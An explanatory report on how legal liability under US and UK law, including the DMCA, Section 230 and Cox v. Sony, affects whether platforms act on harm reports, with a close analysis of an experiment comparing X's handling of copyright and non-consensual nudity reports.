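# How legal liability affects which harm reports AI companies and online platforms act on

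## What a harm report is and what the law can attach to it

A harm report is any message alerting a provider or an authority to harm that content, an AI model or a user has caused or may cause. A provider is a company that hosts other people's posts or runs an AI model. Providers act on some reports and leave others unanswered, and legal liability may explain part of the difference. If a report is made through a statutory channel, a law sets consequences for a provider that ignores a valid report, whereas on a policy channel the provider answers only to its own rules.

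The same picture can fall under both a law and a platform's own rule. In 2024 a woman who found a fake nude image of herself on X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two forms. One was for copyright claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, and the other was for reports under X's own rule against non-consensual nudity. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared what the two forms required. Both asked for her full name, email address, a description, a link to the post and a signature. The nudity form also required an official identity document. The copyright form instead required her street address, a link to the original picture and a legal acknowledgment, and X passed her name, email address and street address on to whoever had posted the image, who may well have been the person she was afraid of.

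She also had to own the copyright, which normally belongs to whoever took the photograph. If someone made the fake from her own selfie, she would have at least an argument that she owned it, but a much weaker one if a friend took the photograph. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, describes the law on AI copyright and deepfake removal as "nascent or nonexistent". The copyright form had a law behind it, unlike the form that fitted her complaint.

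### From intake to appeal

Her report goes through roughly the same stages whichever form she picks. The provider controls most of the intake stage because it designs the form, deciding which harms a person can report and what evidence she must attach. She chooses only which form to use, and some websites offer no contact method at all.

Staff or software then check whether the report is valid. On a statutory channel, the legislature may specify what a valid report must contain, and a report that meets those requirements is a notice, which has legal effect. Providers enforce these requirements. When Qiwei and colleagues sent X a brief copyright message in a trial run, X asked for more information and left the picture up. On a policy channel, the provider sets the requirements and can change them.

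The provider then triages the valid reports, deciding which to handle first. Outsiders rarely see this step, but legal deadlines probably have a large effect on it, because the provider has a reason to handle a report with a deadline before one without.

Who then judges a report's merits varies. On a policy channel, a moderator or software applies the provider's rule. Clayton (2000) pointed out in *Judge & Jury?* that a US host need not judge the merits at all under the DMCA. Clayton worked for the parent company of Demon Internet, a British internet provider, and envied the arrangement. For child abuse images, British providers had handed the judgment to the Internet Watch Foundation, an outside body whose experts decide which images are illegal and advise providers to remove those that are.

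The provider may respond to a report by deleting the post, suspending the account or warning the person who posted. That person can sometimes appeal. In copyright cases the appeal is a counter-notice, a formal request that the host restore the material, and if the complainant still objects, the dispute goes to court. On a policy channel, the provider reviews its own decision, if it offers a review.

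These stages fit a complaint about a single post best. The post has an address, and once the provider removes it, anyone can measure how long that took. A report of a flaw is harder to close. Suppose a user finds that a certain phrasing gets an image generator to undress real people. Deleting one picture leaves the flaw in place. The developer has to reproduce the behaviour, decide whether it counts as a fault and then change the model or its filters, with no obvious point at which the report is resolved.

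In an incident report, a developer tells an authority that its AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Several recent AI laws require these reports. Because the company sends the report rather than receiving it, the main danger is that it won't file one.

### Four legal positions

What happens to a provider that does nothing depends on which of these positions it is in:

1. It has full immunity. No court will hold it liable for the content, whether or not anyone told it. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives platforms this protection when a user defames someone.
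2. It has conditional protection, which it can lose after a report. Under the DMCA, a host keeps its provider safe harbor against copyright claims only if it removes material promptly after a valid notice.
3. It has a direct duty, with a fine for breach. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate imagery without consent after a valid request.
4. It has no rule beyond its own policy. There is no statute to name here; a flaw report that an outside user sends to an AI developer will usually land in this position.

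A company with immunity knows that it will win if it is sued over a harm report, but a company not covered by any specific rule may still face an ordinary negligence claim and cannot be sure how a court would decide it. The two situations look the same to the person who reported the harm, because in either case the company can ignore her without facing a set penalty.

If copyright law holds providers liable for less of what their users do, they lose less by leaving the safe harbor and so have less reason to meet its conditions. In 2026 the US Supreme Court decided an appeal by Cox, a broadband provider that lower courts had held liable for its customers' file-sharing. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) welcomed the result.

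### Section 230 and Zeran v. AOL

Section 230 grew out of two New York cases about early online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the court compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which was liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know about it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the court treated Prodigy as a publisher, liable even for posts it had never seen, because Prodigy screened its bulletin boards and advertised that it did. Under these rulings, a service could increase its liability by moderating its boards.

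Congress reversed that result in 1996. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, forbids courts to treat a provider as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. A second clause protects providers that remove objectionable material in good faith. Together, the clauses make it fairly safe for a provider to either leave a post up or take it down.

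Section 230 does not block federal criminal law, communications privacy law or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking. It also has a one-sentence exception for intellectual property law, which explains the woman's two forms. A copyright owner could still sue X over a user's post, but Section 230 protected X from a woman with a privacy complaint. She could sue the person who posted the picture, if she could find out who it was.

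The statute did not say what happens once someone tells a provider about a harmful post. *Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated* (1997) settled that for most purposes. Chief Judge Wilkinson's opinion took the facts as Kenneth Zeran had pleaded them, because the case never reached trial. On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with slogans mocking the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle, which he could not change because he ran a business from it. Zeran called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post. More advertisements followed, Zeran kept calling AOL, and by April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

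Zeran conceded that AOL was not liable as a publisher. He argued that Section 230 mentions only publishers, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor, like a bookseller who keeps selling a book after learning that it is libellous. The court rejected the distinction and held that AOL was not liable for its delay. Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor is one type of publisher in defamation law, and that a provider that learns of a post has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw it, as publishers do.

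Wilkinson also predicted the effects of the opposite rule. Providers would have to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it, across millions of posts. A provider would risk liability for keeping a post but not for deleting it, so it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages", lawful or not. The removal of lawful posts for this reason is called over-removal. Anyone who disliked a post could start this process just by complaining, and providers would stop looking for bad material themselves, because whatever they found would count as knowledge. Wilkinson's reasoning about incentives is careful, but the opinion contains no data on how providers behave.

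US courts have since found limits to the immunity. In *Doe v. Twitter* (2025), two people sued Twitter over child abuse images of them posted on the platform. The appeals court held Twitter immune for failing to remove the posts, even those already under review, but let two other claims go ahead. Eric Goldman's blog post *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230* quotes the central passage. One claim alleged that Twitter's reporting tools were defectively designed. The other concerned a separate legal duty to report such images promptly to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face Child Sex Abuse Reporting Claims, 9th Circuit Rules* (2025) explained. The plaintiffs still had to prove both. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026) shows that the justices declined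 to hear the case on May 18, 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

Immunity has also become more expensive to use. In August 2026 the same appeals court ruled, in *California v. Meta*, that a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case cannot appeal at once. The court reasoned that the section is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid a lawsuit. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that platforms will now face long and costly lawsuits before they can win dismissal. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, argue that early dismissal was the main benefit of the law. All three writers are committed defenders of Section 230, but their practical point holds. The expense of a lawsuit may give an American provider a reason to answer a report even if it would win in the end.

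### Godfrey v. Demon Internet

Two years after *Zeran*, an English court considered nearly the same facts and reached the opposite result. On January 13, 1997, someone in the United States posted an obscene and defamatory message in the Usenet discussion group soc.culture.thai, forging the name of Laurence Godfrey, a British lecturer. Demon Internet stored a copy on its server for its customers. On January 17, Godfrey faxed Demon's managing director and asked that Demon remove the message. Demon could have deleted it but left it on the server until it expired on about January 27.

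The Defamation Act 1996 gave Demon a defence if it could show three things:

- it was not the author, editor or publisher of the statement;
- it had taken reasonable care;
- it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was contributing to a defamatory publication.

In *Godfrey v Demon Internet Limited*, Mr Justice Morland (1999) accepted that Demon met the first condition. After the fax it could not meet the other two, and he called its defence "in law hopeless". Godfrey claimed damages only for the days after January 17, so the case depended on what Demon did once it knew. When Demon's lawyer cited *Zeran*, Morland answered that the British Act did not adopt the American approach or share its purpose.

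The judge also warned that any damages were likely to be very small. According to Clayton, Demon settled in March 2000 for £5,000, plus £10,000 in a second case that Godfrey had brought over a later post. It also agreed to pay his legal costs, then estimated at about £230,000, so lawyers' fees made up nearly all of what Demon paid for ignoring the fax.

Complaints rose after the 1999 judgment and multiplied after the settlement. Clayton reports that Demon received more complaints in one week of April 2000 than in its entire previous history. He expected cheap providers to decide that checking each complaint cost too much and to delete whatever anyone complained about. Wilkinson had predicted much the same, though Clayton's employer had just lost money under the rule and was lobbying for a different one. The increase shows that people respond to a legal right to complain, but not how many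 complaints were justified or how many lawful posts Demon took down.

The British Act also did not define what counted as sufficient notice from a complainant, as CMS's *Website dangers*, a law firm's warning to site owners, points out. A fax was enough for Godfrey, but a provider could not tell in advance which messages would end its protection, so the safe course was to treat every message as if it would. Regulations made in 2002 later gave providers a further defence, and the operator of a political website relied on it alongside the 1996 Act in an appeal before Mr Justice Stadlen.

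### What the evidence has to separate

If the law affects how providers respond, they should handle reports on statutory channels faster and more often than reports on policy channels. Such a gap would not prove that legal backing is the cause, because the reports also differ in other ways that might get the statutory ones a better response anyway.

Companies such as Disney and Sony send copyright notices through legal teams and automated systems, as Qiwei and colleagues note in their study of the DMCA, while a woman reporting a nude image of herself is often alone and has never done it before. A copyright notice includes a link to the original, so a moderator can compare the two pictures. A moderator can't tell from a nude image whether the person in it consented, and X allows consensual adult nudity, so the nudity alone doesn't show that the image breaks the rules. The copyright form may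 also discourage careless or false reports, since the sender has to sign a legal statement and give a home address. Providers have also had practice with copyright notices, as people filed over 150,000 with X in 2021.

The law itself causes some of these differences. The form asks for a signed statement and a link to the original because of the DMCA, and X presumably keeps staff for copyright notices because ignoring them is expensive. Disney's budget for lawyers, however, has nothing to do with the statute. A fair test would therefore send the same picture to the same host from the same kind of sender and change only the form. Even that test could not separate the effect of X's fear of a lawsuit from the effect of a form that makes a claim easier to check. The combined effect may be more useful to a legislature deciding whether to back flaw reports with a law, since a new law would bring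 its own forms and routines.

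## How copyright law makes ignoring a notice costly

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so an American host can owe damages for a film or photograph that a user posted. Two sections of US copyright law determine how much a host risks by ignoring a complaint. Section 504 sets the damages a court can award, and Section 512, part of the DMCA, lets a host avoid them by following a procedure.

The U.S. Copyright Office's public guide, *Section 512 of Title 17*, describes responding to takedown notices as "always voluntary". But a host has to follow the takedown procedure to gain the provider safe harbor. If it refuses, it has to rely on any other defences it has.

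Section 512 has separate safe harbors for carrying data, caching it, hosting it and linking to it. Broadband companies, which carry data, have no takedown procedure to follow. Ochoa (2026) points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that they have nothing to take down, because the file has already passed through the network by the time anyone complains.

### What a valid notice contains

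A host first has to appoint an agent to receive notices, publish the agent's contact details and register them with the Copyright Office. The copyright owner writes to that agent. According to the text of Section 512 in the U.S. Code, the notice must include substantially all of the following:

1. the signature of the owner or of someone acting for the owner;
2. the name or a description of the copyrighted work;
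3. the material complained of, with enough information for the host to find it;
4. the sender's contact details;
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use;
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

The penalty for perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the copyright owner, so a lawyer who represents a film studio does not commit perjury by wrongly calling a parody an infringement.

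If a notice falls well short of this list, a court cannot use it as evidence that the host knew about the infringement. But if the notice identifies the work and the material and gives contact details but lacks, say, a signature, the host can disregard it only if it promptly tries to reach the sender or takes other reasonable steps to help the sender complete it. This may be why X asked for more information instead of ignoring Qiwei and colleagues when they sent it a brief copyright message.

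A copyright owner can send a notice without registering the work, but the owner of a US work must register it before suing, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes. A woman who reports her own unregistered selfie therefore poses less of a legal threat than a studio that reports a registered film, although their notices have the same legal form.

### Removal and restoration

After a valid notice, the host must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. The statute doesn't set a deadline in hours or days. The Copyright Office believes the right speed depends on the type and size of the provider, and that large companies generally have to move faster than small ones. A host can't be sure in advance how long it has, so it has a reason to act quickly.

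A host can also lose protection without receiving a notice if it knows about an infringement, or about facts that make one obvious, and leaves the material up. But Section 512 does not require the host to look for infringement. Ochoa explains that courts have read the knowledge rule narrowly, so only knowledge of specific infringing items counts. This makes the notice very important in practice, because it identifies the exact item to remove.

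The host then has to tell the user who posted the material that it has been removed. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which must identify the material and where it used to be, and give the user's name, address and telephone number. The user must also accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court and declare, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the host removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification.

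The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant. It must restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant tells the host it has sued the user. If a host wrongly removes a candidate's campaign video ten days before an election, the video will still be offline on polling day, even if the candidate sends a counter-notice within the hour.

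These rules are harder on the user than on the complainant. The user swears to a belief about the merits of the dispute, while the complainant swears only to having authority. The user also has to give a home address to someone who may be about to sue.

The host risks little by removing too much. Section 512 protects it from any claim over a good-faith removal, even if the material turns out to be lawful. If the host removed a subscriber's material because of a notice, it must follow the counter-notice steps to keep this protection.

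### Repeat infringers and false claims

To qualify for any safe harbor, including the one for broadband companies, a provider must also adopt a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell its users about the policy and reasonably implement it. The section does not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances". A host that removes every reported file on time can still lose its protection if it never closes an account.

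Under Section 512, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright must also pay the damages and legal fees of those the false claim injures, including the user and the host. The same applies to a user who lies in a counter-notice. Someone who makes an honest mistake, however careless, is not liable. The section sets no minimum award, so a user whose holiday video disappeared for two weeks may be able to claim very little.

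### How much a copyright owner can win

A copyright owner who wins in court can collect damages without proving a loss. Section 504 of the U.S. Code lets the owner choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The minimum falls to $200 for an innocent infringer, as Sprigman (2024) notes.

Courts award statutory damages for each work infringed, so the total can grow quickly for a provider with many users. If a court held a host liable for 1,000 songs, the host would owe between $750,000 and $30 million under the ordinary limits, even if no one could show that the record companies had lost a single sale.

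### When acting on a report pays

A simple model shows how damages of this size affect a provider's decision. Suppose that it has to act on a report or ignore it without checking whether it is valid. Let:

- q be the chance that the report is valid;
- s be the chance that the provider is held liable if it ignores a valid report;
- L be the loss if that happens;
- R be the gain in reputation from acting on a valid report;
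- W be the cost of a wrong removal.

If the provider acts, it can expect to gain qR and to lose (1 − q)W. If it ignores the report, it can expect to lose qsL. Acting is therefore the better choice when

q(sL + R) > (1 − q)W.

Solving for q gives the threshold above which acting pays:

q* = W / (W + sL + R).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrong removal costs the provider $5 in staff time and annoyed users, and a correct one earns it $1 of goodwill. Let L be $30,000, the most a court can ordinarily award for one work.

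| Chance of liability for ignoring a valid report (s) | Expected legal loss (sL) | Threshold (q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | $3 | 56% |
| 0 (immunity) | $0 | 83% |

With a 1% risk of liability, the provider should act on a type of report even if only 2 in 100 are valid. With immunity, goodwill alone still gives it a reason to act, but only on the most convincing types of report, where at least five in six are valid.

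A small legal risk produces most of the effect. Raising s from 1% to 10% lowers the threshold from 1.6% to about 0.2%, which would change very few decisions. Smaller damages leave the provider more selective. If L is $750 and s is 1%, the threshold is 37%. A legislature that wants providers to take reports seriously but not act on nearly all of them could therefore set a much smaller penalty than copyright law does.

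Providers can also check a report before deciding. Suppose that 70% of reports are valid (q = 0.7) and that a check always gives the right answer. Checking then saves a provider an average of (1 − q)W, or $1.50 per report, compared with removing all reported material unchecked, where W is the cost of a wrong removal. A provider facing a 1% risk of liability will therefore pay up to $1.50 for a check, whether L is $30,000 or $150,000. Higher damages make it more expensive to ignore reports, but they don't make it more worthwhile to find out which ones are true. That would take a higher W, and Section 512 keeps W low by protecting good-faith removals. In the model, providers over-remove, as Wilkinson predicted in *Zeran*, because it saves them money.

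By contrast, an immune provider acts on reports without checking them only if at least 83% are valid. If 70% are valid, it ignores them unless it can check each one for less than 70 cents.

The model treats each report separately, but a broadband company without a working repeat-infringer policy can lose its safe harbor for all its users. The model also assumes that acting on a valid report costs nothing, but a broadband company that closes an account loses the customer's monthly payments whether or not the notice was valid.

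### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications kept most customers who were repeatedly accused of infringement. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music files. Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings and ended with closing the account. It closed 32 accounts for repeated infringement in those two years, about one for every 5,100 notices. Ochoa writes that in the same period Cox cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills.

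In an earlier case brought by the music company BMG, an appeals court held in 2018 that Cox had not reasonably implemented a repeat-infringer policy. Cox therefore had no safe harbor when Sony's case came to trial. In 2019 a jury found that Cox had acted wilfully and awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The total was $1 billion, or roughly $6,000 for every notice Cox had received.

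The record companies had used two theories of secondary liability, which makes one party legally responsible for another's infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that a defendant is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement it could have supervised, and contributorily liable if it helps or encourages the infringer.

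The appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because subscribers paid Cox a flat fee whatever they did online. It upheld the contributory claim, citing evidence that Cox had kept known infringers connected to avoid losing revenue. The court also threw out the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*. The amount of damages was already in doubt when the case reached the Supreme Court, but Cox still faced a finding of liability.

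On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its users to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some customers would infringe was not enough to make it liable.

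The ruling greatly weakens the legal effect of a notice. For more than 50 years, lower courts had asked whether a defendant knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. A notice was strong evidence of that knowledge. Under Thomas's test, a copyright owner can prove that a company read every notice and still lose the contributory claim.

Sony argued that Congress must have expected providers to be liable in such cases, since providers would not otherwise need safe harbors. Thomas answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability". He relied on a clause in Section 512 under which failing to qualify for a safe harbor does not count against a provider's other defenses.

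Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have decided the case on narrower grounds. She pointed out that a notice identifies only an internet connection. After three notices about a family home, Cox would not know who in the household had shared the files, or whether a neighbour had used the Wi-Fi password. The problem is worse for a university or a hospital. She therefore agreed that Cox had not meant to help anyone infringe, but she wanted to keep liability possible for providers that do mean to help.

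Sotomayor objected mainly to the effect of the majority's ruling on incentives. She wrote that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", regardless of what they know or what they do about it. According to the Mass Law Blog, she also noted that Cox's own lawyer had conceded to the court that the safe harbor would not "do anything at all" under such a rule.

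Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reply that Congress never meant the DMCA to define liability. They argue that it guaranteed providers a minimum of protection while courts worked out the liability rules, which could be more generous to providers than the safe harbors. This is a good answer to the claim that the ruling contradicts the statute, but it does not address Sotomayor's point about incentives. In the model, the ruling brings s close to zero for access providers. If losing a customer also costs a broadband company more than the goodwill from closing the account is worth, the company is never better off closing it, even when the notice is certainly right.

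### Why hosts still have a reason to act

Unlike Cox, hosts store the infringing copies on their own servers. Ochoa argues that they can still face claims of direct liability, which treats the host itself as the infringer because its server supplies the copy, and vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not review. Neither claim requires proof of knowledge or intent, so the Court's ruling on intent does not protect hosts against them. The Section 512 safe harbor does, and Ochoa concludes that hosts still have a strong incentive to answer notices.

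Several lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg agreed. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026), law professor Justin Hughes says vicarious liability remains a danger for hosts, because a copyright owner may be able to show that pirated works draw users to a site and keep them there. Cox's argument that it charged a flat fee would not help a site that earns more from advertising the longer people stay.

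Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer, told Bloomberg that the decision was no "get-out-of-jail-free card" for ignoring notices. One reason she gave was that Thomas had described Cox's warnings and suspensions in detail, which suggested to her that a provider's response still matters to the court. Her argument is weaker than Ochoa's because, although Thomas used the warnings to show that Cox had not encouraged piracy, he also held that failing to prevent infringement does not by itself create liability. A third lawyer, Jeffrey Wakolbinger, expected respectable marketplaces to keep acting on notices, partly because enforcement is "good business". In the model, that reason is part of R and would exist without any law.

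Other lawyers think the ruling reaches much further. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Will Also Benefit From ISPs' High Court Copyright Win* (2026) reports that some thought the new requirement would be almost impossible to meet in suits against other online platforms as well. Cotropia and Gibson, who welcome the decision, accept that it creates some uncertainty for hosts such as YouTube, because a host can now argue that it lacked intent even after receiving a notice about a specific video.

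Ochoa's argument seems the most convincing for hosts, since it rests on liability that the court left in place. Even a small risk of liability can also make the safe harbor worth keeping. With the invented numbers above, if the ruling cut a host's risk of liability tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, its threshold for removing material would rise from a 1.6% chance of infringement to only 14%.

### What has happened since

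The decision has already led copyright owners to drop lawsuits. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that record companies dropped their cases against the internet providers Verizon and Altice within weeks of the ruling. Film companies gave up a case against another provider, RCN, and a similar one against WideOpenWest ended a month later. RCN says that the record companies' remaining suit against it is the last of its kind, although a case against its sister company Grande has not formally closed. Hosts can be less sure that the ruling protects them. Ochoa notes that one court has already distinguished *Cox*, on grounds he considers tenuous.

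The dropped cases suggest that copyright owners expect to lose against access providers, but they don't show how Verizon now responds to notices. Comparing account closures before and after March 2026 might reveal little, because Cox closed so few accounts even when it could have owed a fortune. Warnings per notice would be a more sensitive measure, since providers sent far more warnings than they closed accounts and could save money by stopping them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could investigate whether providers respond to the ruling by abandoning the DMCA's requirements.

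The head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, wants Congress to consider going further. In *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court's 'Shocking' Cox Opinion* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), she criticises the court for discarding decades of law with so little analysis. *Copyright Chief Says Cox Ruling Merits Congressional Action* (Moreno, 2026) reports that she told senators in May that the decision "left a bit of a hole in the law". *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (Bercu, 2026) rejects her reading and maintains that the court did not tell internet providers to ignore infringement. The opinion contains no such instruction, but a company can still lose its reason to act on notices without one.

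Congress could close this gap by writing a broader standard of contributory liability into the Copyright Act. Another option in the Congressional Research Service's briefing is to make some of the DMCA's conditions compulsory. At least some providers would then have a legal duty to meet those conditions, which are now required only for protection from liability.

Several bills in Congress propose a different approach, site blocking. The Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act, which Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced in January 2025, would let copyright owners ask a federal court to order the blocking of foreign websites that infringe on a large scale. In the Senate, the Block BEARD Act would allow what Legis1, a legislative news service, calls "no-fault injunctions" against such sites, which a court could issue without finding the internet provider at fault. The idea predates *Cox*, but according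 to PYMNTS's *Congress Eyes Unified Pirate Site-Blocking Bill After Supreme Court Copyright Decision* (2026), the ruling made it more urgent.

At a House hearing covered in IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026), Chris Floyd of the film company Amblin Entertainment, who supports site blocking, said that traffic to targeted pirate sites had fallen by 70% in Portugal, and cited a 25% fall in Australia in one year. His company would benefit from a site-blocking law, and these falls may partly reflect people moving to sites that the courts have not yet blocked.

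Site blocking would also give broadband companies little reason to act on ordinary notices. A company would have to obey a judge's order to block a site, but it could still ignore a copyright owner's complaint about one of its subscribers with almost no risk of contributory liability.

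## The X experiment that reported the same images under copyright and under site policy

In 2024 Qiwei and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Michigan, posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's rule against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. The other 25 were all still online three weeks after they were reported.

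The researchers released the paper in September 2024. Hindi (2026) reports the same results in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* and says they will be published at CSCW, a computing conference, in October 2026.

### How the researchers set it up

The researchers invented five women to avoid circulating a real victim's picture. They prompted an image generator for topless pictures of white women in their mid-20s to mid-30s, then ran each face through facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to make sure it didn't match anyone. They kept the women similar in age and race because X might treat victims differently based on those traits. The university's review board classed the study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects. The researchers still took precautions, such as not promoting the posts and avoiding Reddit, where volunteer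 moderators would have had to look at the images.

The researchers opened ten X accounts within three days to post the pictures. The accounts had no profile photo or biography, and each followed 10 to 15 popular accounts about cooking, sport, photography or pets. Over two days, each account posted all five pictures once, with hashtags that marked them as pornography. The researchers sent the reports from five more accounts, one for each invented woman.

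The researchers waited 10 to 12 days to see whether X would find the images before anyone reported them. It evidently didn't, since all 50 were still up. The researchers then reported every post from five of the accounts under the nudity rule and, a week later, every post from the other five as copyright infringement. Each woman sent five reports by each route, all about copies of the same picture.

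In pretests, the researchers found that the menu beside each post on X had no copyright option, so they used web forms for both copyright and site-policy reports. They also found that a visible watermark on the original picture did not affect how fast X removed a copy. Reporting one copy did not lead X to remove another, even on the same account, so a victim would have to find and report each copy.

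### Results

After a copyright report, X took 20.3 hours on average to remove an image, and the fastest removal took about 13 hours. It temporarily suspended all five accounts that had posted those images and emailed them the complaint. The nudity reports led to no removals, no penalties and no messages to the posters, and the women who sent them got no response. Yet under X's written nudity rule, anyone who first posts an intimate image without consent is supposed to be suspended immediately and permanently.

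The two groups of posts were otherwise very similar. Posts in the copyright group averaged 7 views and those in the other group averaged 9, and nobody liked, shared or commented on any of them. X deleted five copies of each woman's picture and left five identical copies online, although she had complained about all ten.

### Could it have been chance?

The 25-to-0 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because X probably did not make 25 separate decisions in each group. It removed the copyright images in batches, one woman's copies at a time. Each woman's five copies were on five different accounts, so X probably handled each sender's complaints together. The researchers had filed a separate report for each post to make independent reviews more likely. They had also calculated that 34 reports would be enough for the experiment, but that calculation treated every report as independent.

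Counting accounts instead of reports is more cautious. Five of the ten accounts lost all their images and five lost none. If the reporting route made no difference and the researchers picked the copyright group at random, they had a 1 in 252 chance of picking exactly the five accounts that lost their images, because there are 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten. Including the equally striking opposite result, in which only the nudity reports worked, gives a two-sided probability of 2/252, or about 0.8%.

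The reports came in batches, so an even stricter count would be by sender. Each of the five women complained by both routes, and the copyright route was more successful every time. If each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of all five coming out the same way would be 2 in 32.

| What counts as one case | Number of cases | Probability of a complete split by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A report | 25 against 25 | about 1 in 63 trillion |
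| A posting account | 5 against 5 | about 0.8% |
| A sender who used both routes | 5 pairs | about 6% |

The 0.8% figure is valid only if the researchers assigned the accounts at random, and the paper does not state whether they did. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the accounts were so alike that even a careless split would probably not have produced it, and the pretests had already suggested a very large difference.

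The small number of independent cases is a bigger problem for the claim that X never acts on nudity reports. If X acted on 11% of them, 25 independent reports would all fail about one time in 20. With only five independent batches, all five would fail about that often even if X acted on 45%. The experiment is good evidence that removal rates differed widely between the two routes, but not that the rate for nudity reports was zero.

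### Other differences between the reports

The researchers sent the copyright reports a week after the nudity reports, for what they call logistical reasons. The nudity reports were still pending when the copyright reports arrived, yet X dealt with the copyright reports in about a day and did not act on the nudity reports. A backlog of moderation work from the first week could explain this only if it affected nudity reports but not copyright notices.

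The messages also differed in length and content. The nudity message was 18 words long and said only that the picture showed the sender, that she did not consent and that X should remove it. The copyright message was nearly 200 words long and included a demand for removal, an acknowledgment that false claims can lead to damages and a statement under penalty of perjury. The researchers had wanted the two messages to be almost the same, but their brief copyright message failed in the pretests. Some of the gap may come from the longer message looking more serious, but the researchers could not tell how much because they did not send X a long, formal nudity report.

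A more serious problem is that X required an identity document only for nudity reports. The five women did not exist, so they had no genuine documents, and the paper does not say what the researchers submitted, if anything. X may have rejected all 25 nudity reports because the document was missing or unconvincing, in which case a real woman with a passport might have had more success.

Even so, X never asked for a document. The DMCA gave it a reason to reply to the brief copyright message in the pretests, but no law gave it a similar reason to answer an incomplete nudity report. Real victims do have documents, yet *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), an interview study with 13 victims by some of the same researchers, found platforms' reporting processes "hostile, opaque, and ineffective". That makes the missing document less likely to be the whole explanation, though the finding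 is about platforms in general, not how X treats a report with valid identification.

X does not seem to have checked the copyright claims closely either. It accepted all 25, although the supposed owners were fictional, the researchers had generated their street addresses at random, and probably no one owned the copyright in the AI-generated images. X's willingness to remove images on such claims would also help someone making a false claim. The paper's lead author, Qiwei Li, warned in Hindi's article that laws requiring fast removal risk "collateral damage".

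### Liability, routine and consent

Li concludes that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." *New Research Highlights X's Failures in Removing Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Iyer, 2024) quotes a similar view from Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against this kind of abuse. She says that "property rights matter, privacy rights don't". The experiment partly supports both views, but it does not show how the law produced the gap.

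One possible explanation for the difference is that X feared liability. The chance of being held liable, which is s in the model of a provider's choice, was above zero for the copyright reports, but Section 230 kept it close to zero for the nudity reports.

X may also have acted on the copyright notices out of routine. Iyer points out that platforms built their notice systems to comply with the DMCA. After more than 25 years, an employee may process a copyright notice without thinking about a lawsuit. The nudity reports had no such law behind them, and X may have ignored them because it had too few staff to read them. CIPPIC's *X Marks the Spot*, a commentary from a Canadian law clinic, notes that Elon Musk fired 80% of the company's trust and safety department in 2022.

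Legal pressure may have influenced which work X kept doing after its staff cuts, since in 2024 it still had enough people or software to answer copyright notices within a day. But a platform with a well-funded safety team might show a much smaller gap than X did, even with the same legal incentives.

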